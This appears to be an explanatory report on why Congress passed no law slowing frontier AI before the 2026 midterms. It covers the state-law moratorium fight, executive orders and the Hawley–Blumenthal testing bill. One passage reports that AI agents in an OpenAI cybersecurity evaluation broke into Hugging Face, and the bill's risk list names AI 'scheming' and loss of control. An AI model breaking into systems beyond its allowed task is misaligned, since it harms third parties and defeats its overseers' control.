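# Would Congress pass a law slowing AI development before the 2026 midterms?

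## The question, and how a bill becomes federal law

The Republican Party won the US presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and it still held all three at the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Between the two elections, AI companies released a series of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and members of both parties wrote bills to restrain them. None of those bills became law, and by election day Congress had enacted no statute that restricted how companies train frontier models or when they release them.

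The National Archives' *Public Laws*, a running list of the laws of the 2026 session, supports this, since it lists no title about AI. Titles aren't conclusive, because Congress often puts small provisions in big bills, and the two appropriations acts from the start of 2026 total 735 pages. But in mid-September, reporters who cover Congress were still writing that it had done nothing to restrain AI, so only the weeks since then need a closer look. President Trump approved 18 bills in October, totaling 40 pages. The longest, at five pages, requires online dating services to warn their members about fraudsters. Others transfer land, adjust the boundary of a military park or target illegally caught red snapper. The White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 1744 and H.R. 8205 Signed into Law* (2026) adds two from election day, one on a religious freedom commission and one on treatments for the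 nerve disease ALS.

### What counts as slowing AI down

A law can deal with AI and slow nothing. Whether Congress "significantly slowed" AI therefore depends on what a law does to a developer's schedule, and the bills of these two years proposed three different things:

- A training limit stops or caps the building of models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted one: a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would match or exceed people across most tasks and might escape their control, as Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).
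- A release delay lets a company build a model but makes it wait, or submit to tests, before offering it to others. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would send advanced models through an Energy Department testing program.
- A disclosure duty makes a company publish plans or report incidents. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, would have large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

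A training limit would count as a significant slowdown, but a disclosure requirement alone would not, because a company could publish its safety plan and keep training. Release delays are harder to classify because their effect depends on how long they can last. A two-week test with a fixed deadline would have little effect, while a test that an agency could extend at will might delay a model for months. Scope also matters, because bills often apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation such as 10^26 operations, and developers who stay below it can continue as before.

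Two kinds of bill are hard to classify. The first would require a kill switch, a way to shut down an AI system quickly, which delays nothing until someone uses it. The second covers electricity or data centers and can make AI more expensive to build without regulating models directly. A ban on new data centers would work much like a limit on training, because training needs data centers, but higher electricity costs probably would not.

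### The AI laws Congress did pass

The best-known AI law Congress passed in this period is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a victim reports it. The act imposes no requirements on companies for training AI models, however capable the models are.

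The annual defense authorization, which Trump signed in December 2025, contains a good deal about how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such provisions affect AI developers, if at all, as suppliers to the government. Senator Cornyn's office also lists the GUARD Act in a release on bills signed into law. The Act lets the Department of War set up a defense AI institute to work on innovation, training and readiness.

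Early in 2026 Congress also largely rejected the administration's proposed deep cuts to science funding, and Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package that explicitly supports AI research, technical standards and shared research infrastructure. If these laws changed the pace of AI at all, they sped it up. None of them imposes even a disclosure requirement on developers of frontier models.

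### The path of a bill

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so an introduction is very weak evidence that a bill will pass. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Each bill goes to a committee that handles its subject, and most never leave committee. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing and a "markup", the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House or Senate.

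A bill that survives committee then needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. Those leaders, House Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana and Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota, were not keen. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Thune was working on an AI bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but was unsure it would advance. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote on AI. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge over China.

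Johnson's other reasons seemed inconsistent. In Shutt's *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability* (2026), the Speaker cites a 273-page report from a bipartisan task force in December 2024 as proof that Congress was ready for AI. Moments later he says Congress cannot turn the report into a law because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like."

House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor once 218 of them, a majority of the full House, have signed it. This is rare, and no AI bill reached the floor this way. In November 2025, a petition brought up the Epstein Files Transparency Act after months of resistance from Speaker Johnson, and the bill became law within days. That petition needed a persistent sponsor and a handful of Republicans willing to sign against their own leadership.

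Passing a bill is harder in the Senate than in the House. Final passage takes a simple majority, but senators can filibuster a bill by keeping debate open indefinitely, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Senators don't have to keep talking to filibuster. If the majority leader cannot find 60 votes, the bill usually stops there.

The Ratepayer Protection Act would have made very large electricity users, especially data centers, pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause (Jones, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, 2026). A House committee approved it unanimously in July 2026, although Davidson reported that late changes had turned the data center industry against it (*Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). The full House passed it on September 16 (Santaliz, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, 2026) by a vote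 of 417 to 3 (Hale, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, 2026).

Two weeks later, on September 30, Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, ending its chances for the season. They dismissed it as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026), even though almost every House Democrat who voted had just supported it. This bill was easier to pass than other AI legislation. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had called it "relatively toothless" and the only AI-related step that Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

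There are three ways to avoid the 60-vote hurdle, at least partly. The quickest is unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Congress handles much of its minor business this way. It is very unlikely to work for anything contentious, and objections stopped two AI safety bills on the Senate floor.

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans used it for the large tax and spending law that the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final* records as approved on July 4, 2025, and again for the Secure America Act in June 2026. But each provision must have more than an incidental effect on the budget. A rule that forbids companies to train models above some size would spend nothing and raise almost no revenue, so any senator could challenge it, and keeping it in the bill would take 60 votes.

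That leaves must-pass bills, which Congress cannot easily let fail and which therefore attract unrelated measures, called riders. The main ones are the annual defense authorization and the laws that fund the government. Congress had already extended government funding on September 2, 2026, so there was no shutdown deadline at the end of that month to force passage of a funding bill that could include an AI measure. The defense authorization for the coming year was not yet law on election day. Riders also need the consent of the leaders who negotiate the final text, and those same leaders saw no case for an AI vote.

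A bill that passes both chambers in identical form goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In mid-September 2026, President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call.

### The arithmetic

The 2024 elections gave Republicans a narrow majority in the House and a somewhat more comfortable one in the Senate. Two independents, Sanders and Angus King of Maine, sit with the Senate Democrats and count as Democrats here. Deaths, resignations and special elections later moved the House numbers by a few seats, but Republicans kept their narrow majority.

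| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 220 | 53 |
| Democrats | 215 | 47 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 51, after 60 to end debate |
| Democrats that a united Republican party needed | 0 | 7 |
| Republicans that a united Democratic party needed | 3 | 13 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed for an override, with every Democrat in favor | 75 | 20 |

A Republican AI bill needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate even if no Republican defected, while a bill that came mainly from Democrats needed 13 Republican votes there. With every House member voting, Republicans could lose two of their own members and still pass a bill without Democratic support.

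If Trump had vetoed an AI bill, Congress would have struggled to override him. Even with every Democrat in favor, more than a third of the Republicans in each chamber would have had to vote against their own president in an election year. Republicans were reluctant to do this even when little was at stake. In January 2026 the House tried and failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills, on a Colorado water pipeline and on tribal land in Florida, which had both passed Congress without controversy. In practice, a bill to slow AI could become law only if Trump signed it or at least let it take effect without his signature.

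### The calendar

Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by the end die. The current one began on January 3, 2025 and runs to January 3, 2027. A government shutdown took up much of autumn 2025, and by Shutt's count, the House was in session for only 72 days in 2026 before the midterms. It met for less than two weeks in August and September combined.

Pressure to act on AI was at its highest in those weeks. Several heads of AI companies had just warned of the dangers, and McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate than before but without a quick path to a law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to put off the recess until the chamber had passed AI safeguards. Johnson refused, and the House left on September 16, a day earlier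 than planned, for seven weeks of campaigning. AI was not the only issue members left behind, since Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, could have forced a vote on impeaching the defense secretary had they stayed until Thursday.

On the same day, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut." The Senate stayed a little longer, into the week of September 28. After that, both chambers were away until mid-November, as Shutt had predicted in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (2026). The October signatures were mostly for a backlog of bills that Congress had already passed.

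The House scheduled 20 more voting days for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. A law passed then would not count as passed before the midterms. The National Archives lists 11 more laws between election day and November 23, and none of their titles mentions AI either.

### Where the administration started

Trump took office already wanting fewer rules on AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. These requirements did not delay training or release. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders.

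A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, followed three days later. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan.

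The result, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out on July 23, 2025. It treats AI as a race that the United States has to win, and most of its recommendations would speed AI up by repealing rules that hinder it, easing permits for data centers and power plants, and selling American AI to allies. It also recommends that a center in the Commerce Department work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It does not recommend that Congress make companies wait for the results. The administration later held up some releases, but through executive controls rather than a new statute.

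The plan also tried to discourage state AI laws, which several states were writing. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related money, and to give less where those laws might make the funding less effective. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a proposal to block state AI laws.

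## The Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99–1 to reject a proposal that began as a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The proposal was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress often replaces the state rules it preempts with a federal rule, but this proposal did not include one. The fight over it therefore showed how many Republicans would accept having almost no AI-specific regulation.

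The vote also left states free to try to slow AI by limiting training or delaying releases. In June 2025, New York was close to enacting a safety law modeled on a bill that California's governor had vetoed, as Kohler (2025) noted in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* A ten-year ban would have blocked such state laws while Congress set no limits of its own.

### From a position paper to the House budget bill

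Adam Thierer, a fellow at a free-market think tank, first suggested blocking state AI laws in a 2024 paper, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He modeled the idea on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access for three years. Congress later made that ban permanent.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the committee's part of the budget bill in May 2025. The provision was in a section on upgrading the Commerce Department's computer systems. Three days later the committee voted down an amendment to remove it and advanced the moratorium, as Hendrix reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025).

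The House text would have barred states from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". In the Senate's later wording, the last term covers any process based on statistics or machine learning that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants or screens tenants would probably qualify. The moratorium would also have blocked enforcement of existing state laws. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as rules against deceptive business practices, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. Before the floor vote, House Republicans also exempted state laws with criminal penalties.

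The House passed the whole budget bill on May 22 by 215–214, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. That vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because the moratorium was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. Even Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who defended it in committee, called it "a messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when it got through the House, according to Nextgov's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

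### Fitting the ban into reconciliation

Republicans were using reconciliation, so the Byrd Rule required every provision to have a real effect on the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws costs the federal government nothing and would almost certainly have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, instead made the ban a condition of receiving federal money.

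Cruz's June 5 text would have withheld broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *AI Law Preemption Report*, 2025). The money came from a $42 billion program that pays for internet connections, mostly in places that lack them. On June 22, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this version satisfied the Byrd Rule (ML Strategies, 2025). Cruz then narrowed the condition so that it applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025).

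Tying the moratorium to broadband grants solved the procedural problem but created a political one. Rural states wanted the money, and opponents warned that a state that regulated AI might lose its share of the full $42 billion. Axios (2025) judged that the condition had "backfired".

The opponents' concern about the wording was reasonable, at least for the last version of the text, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. If a state took any of the new $500 million and then broke the moratorium, federal officials could cancel "grant funds awarded to" that state, and the clause did not limit them to canceling the new money. A state could avoid this risk by turning down the new money, but its governor would then have had to give up federal funds to keep the state's AI laws.

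### The case for one national rule

Supporters mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was very hard to imagine complying with them all. Supporters said small companies would suffer most because they have few lawyers. Many added that China would gain from any delay. The Texas Tribune (2025) quotes Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project as saying that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the United States in a race with China.

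California worried conservatives in particular. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* argues that because most AI companies are there, California's rules could become a national standard that voters in other states never chose. This was also the best reply to Republicans who talked about states' rights. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* said a vote against the moratorium would "empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville," and noted that Republicans had just voted to overturn California's stricter car emissions rules for the same reason.

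The concern that California would set AI policy for the whole country is a strong argument for a federal AI law, but a weaker one for this moratorium. Congress could address that concern by setting a national policy. The moratorium would instead have left most of AI without specific rules for up to ten years, in the hope that Congress would write some in that time. Obernolte argued that Congress had to "go first" and define which areas belonged to the states, but the text defined almost none.

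### Who defected, and why

The opponents wanted quite different things. Many had no objection to fast AI development.

State officials were defending their own powers. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general asked Congress in May to reject the moratorium. Obernolte told Privacy Daily (2025) that their argument about consumer protection was "spurious", since general laws against deception would still apply. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. So did legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. A Minnesota legislator pointed out that many other industries already cope with rules that differ from state to state.

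Child-safety advocates feared the moratorium would block laws that states had passed because Congress had not acted. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

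Populists on the right distrusted the companies. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast to attack an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", and texted Trump urging him to stay neutral, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Many of these conservatives were still angry about how social media companies had moderated posts during the pandemic. Greene came closest to worrying about frontier AI itself. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so stopping states from regulating it was potentially dangerous.

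The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage said that everyone in the conservative movement agreed on the need to beat China and disagreed only on how, which is very different from wanting to slow AI down.

The provision to block state AI laws lost by 98 votes despite support from Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Republican leaders of both chambers, and companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI.

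### The compromise that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator Cruz most needed. Her state has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, that restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without permission. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing general laws on matters such as online child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

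States could keep those laws only if the laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the exemption would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which is close to what "disproportionate" means. Arnold and Bullock conceded that other readings were possible but expected years of lawsuits, because a company could go to court whenever a state tried to enforce such a law.

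Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, made a similar objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She was concerned that states and parents would have to prove that a law was not too burdensome. More than 130 child-safety and consumer groups raised much the same concern. Blackburn backed out on Monday night and joined Cantwell in offering a one-line amendment to strike the whole section.

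### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Before the vote, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He then withdrew it, said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. By then, voting for the moratorium could not save it and could only annoy a senator's own governor, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was fighting Trump over the budget bill as a whole and had played little part in the AI dispute.

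The contested vote that Cruz avoided would have been a better guide to senators' opinions than the 99–1 result. An amendment to strike the moratorium needed 51 votes if everyone voted, because a tie would have defeated it. With all 47 Democrats in favor, it needed four Republicans. Blackburn and Josh Hawley publicly opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment. A fourth was probably available, because ML Strategies had counted "several" Republican senators with objections a few days earlier. But a contested vote would have been close, with most Republican senators on Cruz's side. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and welcomed the result, said that hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

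The 99 senators did not all favor regulating AI, or even letting states do it. Cruz continued to oppose new rules and objected to an AI safety bill on the Senate floor in September 2026. Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle. In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she says Congress cannot block the states until it passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy.

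The vote does show that a few Republicans could stop a deregulatory measure that their leaders wanted. CalMatters (2025) described the revolt as small but sufficient, given the party's slim majority. Republican leaders also wanted to pass the budget bill by July 4 and could not risk it over AI. The Senate passed the bill 51–50 a few hours after the AI vote, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

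### The second attempt, in the defense bill

Guthrie promised to keep trying. In November 2025, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill. Trump had let others do most of the public arguing in June, but this time he posted in support, asking for a single federal standard in either the defense bill or a separate one.

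Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill could be filibustered, so Republicans would have needed Democratic votes. They had no agreed federal standard to offer in return, and the opponents from the summer objected again, including Hawley, Greene, Sanders and dozens of attorneys general. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also spoke out against the plan. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the plan, and the version that Trump signed that month did not block state AI laws.

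### The December 2025 executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an order, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full. It sets out a policy of having "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI and gives federal officials these instructions:

| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline | Limit |
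|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | Judges decide whether a law stands |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | The list cancels no law |
| Commerce Department | Deny some leftover broadband money to states on the list | 90 days | Only as far as federal law allows |
| All agencies | Assess whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None | Congress controls the terms of many grants |
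| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | The commission has only the powers Congress gave it |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when a state law that makes AI alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception | 90 days | A policy statement does not bind courts |
| White House advisers | Draft a preemption bill | None | Congress has to pass it |

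The broadband condition repeats Cruz's idea with much less money behind it. The order names only one state law, a Colorado statute against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning software that treats protected groups unfairly. But California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

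Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) is basically right that a president has no power to block state AI laws, though news outlets widely reported that Trump had done so. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and the regulations they authorize override conflicting state laws, but a president's instructions to his own staff do not. After Trump's order, a state could go on enforcing its AI laws until a court ruled against it. The order calls for acting "with the Congress" to get a national standard, which would be unnecessary if the president could impose one.

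The order's exemptions are also narrower than some accounts suggest. They cover state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI, but they apply only to the bill that the advisers were to draft. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Nextgov described these laws as exempt from the order itself.

The order did not stop state legislators from proposing AI laws. Six months later, *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026) reported that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had counted more state AI bills in 2026 than in the year before. Most bills never become law, so the count is better evidence of legislators' willingness to regulate AI than of what companies had to do. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may still have softened some of the bills.

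### Gridlock or opposition?

By the end of 2025 Congress had failed twice to deregulate AI, and the same Congress then failed to restrict it. One explanation is that American legislation is so hard to pass that most ambitious proposals fail, whatever their aim. Blackburn made a similar point on the Senate floor: "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology."

The case for gridlock is fairly good. The president, the leaders of both chambers and several of the world's richest companies supported preemption, and in the summer it could have passed by a simple majority. A limit on training had none of these backers and needed 60 votes. Since preemption still failed, a training limit would probably have failed even with far more support, so its failure is weak evidence of how members felt about it. Online privacy is a precedent. Members of both parties have wanted a federal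 law for years, and Kohler blames disputes over preemption for the failure of recent attempts.

Any federal AI law faced the same dispute. Companies wanted relief from state laws in exchange for accepting federal rules, while governors and many Democrats would not give up state laws for weak federal rules. Kohler expected that another attempt to block state laws would need either a second budget bill or a deal between the parties, and thought a deal particularly unlikely. By February 2026 Obernolte was saying that preemption and federal rules had to come in the same bill, and he later combined them in a draft he wrote with Lori Trahan.

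However, gridlock hurt supporters of a federal limit more than it hurt AI companies. Federal law did not already limit the training of frontier models, so when Congress failed to act, they got nothing. AI companies that lost the preemption fight still had to deal with the states, but they could keep training. Gridlock was also not total, since the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, while the moratorium was still moving through the House.

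Fighting preemption also doesn't make a Republican a likely vote for a federal limit. Opposing preemption carried little political risk. A senator who did it sided with the governor and attorney general back home, pleased parents' groups, and left the hard choices to state legislatures. Voting for a training limit would have meant defying the president and taking the blame if China pulled ahead. The Republicans who opposed preemption also gave reasons that were mostly about children, musicians and the powers of the states, and a senator can care about all of those without wanting to delay frontier models.

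If the Senate had abolished the filibuster in 2025, preemption might well have passed in some form, because leaders wanted it and most Republicans seemed willing. Gridlock was enough to stop a federal restriction on AI, but even without gridlock, a training limit would very likely have failed because it had no committee chair to advance it, no leader to schedule it and no president to sign it. Among the Republican senators who led the revolt, Hawley went furthest toward federal restrictions, in the testing bill he wrote with Blumenthal.

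## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill for mandatory testing before release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025, three months after the Senate refused to block state AI laws. The bill would require every frontier model developer to take part in a federal testing program. Developers who refused would not be allowed to release their models. The text doesn't require models to pass the tests, though some press reports said it did, so the bill would probably have slowed AI much less than those reports implied.

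### What the text requires

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 executive order, which has been revoked. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Senators could filibuster that resolution as they could a bill, because S. 2938 provides no expedited procedure for it.

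In practice, the threshold would rarely change. More models would cross it as computing became cheaper, and the department could not raise it to exempt the ordinary ones. Nor could the department lower it to catch a dangerous model trained more efficiently, a problem that Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also raises.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, including by taking steps to start a training run. This could include many more companies than the few that build frontier models from scratch. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so a startup that downloads a free model above the threshold and retrains it for legal work might count.

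Each developer would have to participate in the testing program and give the energy secretary, on request, whatever materials the program needed. These could include the system's code, its training data, details of its design, and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are the most sensitive because anyone who has them, and enough computers, can run a copy of the model.

The bill would ban anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting both duties. A developer that failed to meet them or violated the ban would owe at least $1 million per day of violation.

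The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would run classified tests at least as sophisticated as the attacks a model is likely to face, including attempts to trick it into ignoring its safety rules, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. The purpose is to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which the system deceives its designers or operators.

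Parts of that list would be hard to test for. It includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which nobody can observe by examining an unreleased model. The definition of loss of control also covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which every chatbot sometimes does.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI chips and cloud computing. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill would only require officials to study nationalization, which attracted much attention, and Congress would have to pass another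 law to carry it out. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Taking part without having to pass

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a model's release depends only on whether its developer is cooperating. The bill contains no safety criteria and gives no official the job of approving models. Two articles get this wrong. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) says a developer could not release a model to consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says developers would submit information "for testing and approval before deployment".

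S. 2938 would not stop a company from releasing a model that tests had found dangerous, as long as the company had handed over everything the department asked for. If the tests showed that a new model was very good at helping criminals break into hospital computers, the department would send the company a formal report on the risks, and the company could release the model the next day.

The bill also sets no waiting period, and it does not explicitly require tests to finish, or even begin, before release. The program must "offer" testing and the developer must "participate", but the bill does not define participation.

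| | A developer that cooperates | A developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model above the threshold | Allowed | No ban, but possible daily fines |
| Using the finished model inside the company | Allowed | No ban, but daily fines |
| Selling access to it or publishing its weights | Allowed | Banned, with daily fines |
| Releasing it after alarming test results | Allowed | Banned, with daily fines |

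The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover a company's own use of its models. This is a large omission because companies use their strongest models for their own research before selling them. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) strongly supports the bill but criticizes the lack of required disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses it internally.

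This criticism is mostly right, because the bill does not require companies to announce new models, and officials could not ask about a model they did not know existed. If they did know of an unreleased model, the department could arguably ask about it, since the duty to hand over materials does not depend on a release and the definition of a developer mentions training runs.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The sponsors later cited attacks by rogue agents as a reason to pass their bill. But OpenAI was operating these agents itself, so a ban on giving customers access to a model would not have prevented the break-in.

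### How it could still cause delay

The bill might have unintentionally delayed some releases when it first took effect. Because it sets no later starting date, its ban would apply as soon as it became law, but the program would not have to exist until 90 days later. A court would probably not punish a company for failing to join a program that nobody had set up, but a cautious company might still have postponed a launch until its lawyers were sure.

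The secretary's power to decide what the program needs could cause longer delays. The bill sets no deadline for the department to confirm that a developer has complied, and no procedure for appealing a refusal. An official who wanted to hold up a model could keep asking for more material. The company could sue, but the lawsuit might take longer than the delay itself.

A dispute over one model could also affect all of a company's other frontier models, because the ban applies to any developer that is out of compliance. Since "deploy" includes providing access, the company might have to cut off customers already using its older models.

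Lack of money could also cause delays. The bill provides no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026), so the department would have to hire testers and pay for computing from its existing budget. With several developers each releasing a few models a year, a small staff would soon have a backlog. The backlog would delay releases, with no time limit, if the secretary decided that "participating" meant waiting for the report, but not if developers could release models while they waited.

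The bill's effect would have depended a lot on who ran the Energy Department. Trump's energy secretary would have had little reason to slow American developers, although the administration did hold up some releases in 2026 by other means. The most likely effect before 2029 was some extra paperwork and perhaps a few weeks' delay for the first models. But if the bill had become law in 2026, the program would have lasted until 2033, mostly under Trump's successors. A later president who wanted to slow AI could have used the same law to hold a model back for months.

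### Why the ban matters more than the fine

The minimum fine comes to $365 million for a full year. Biometric Update judged it high enough to hurt even the largest companies and to discourage them from treating it as a cost of doing business. That looks doubtful given the largest AI companies' current revenue. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, or about $274 million a day. One company's minimum daily fine would equal about five minutes of that combined revenue. A company with a tenth of the total, $10 billion a year, would lose less than 4% of its revenue to a full year of minimum fines.

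The bill sets a minimum fine but no maximum. If a fine near the minimum were the only risk, a large developer might well pay it and release its model anyway, especially if a rival was about to release a better one.

The ban makes this much harder, because releasing the model would itself be illegal. The Justice Department could probably ask a judge to order the company to stop, although the bill doesn't mention court orders, and defying a judge could cost far more than $1 million a day. Company directors also generally can't break the law just because it is profitable. Large customers, including the federal government, would be reluctant to depend on a product the seller had no right to sell.

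Small developers would have more to fear from the fine. A startup that modified someone else's model and misunderstood its duties could go bankrupt within weeks.

### Hawley's case for testing

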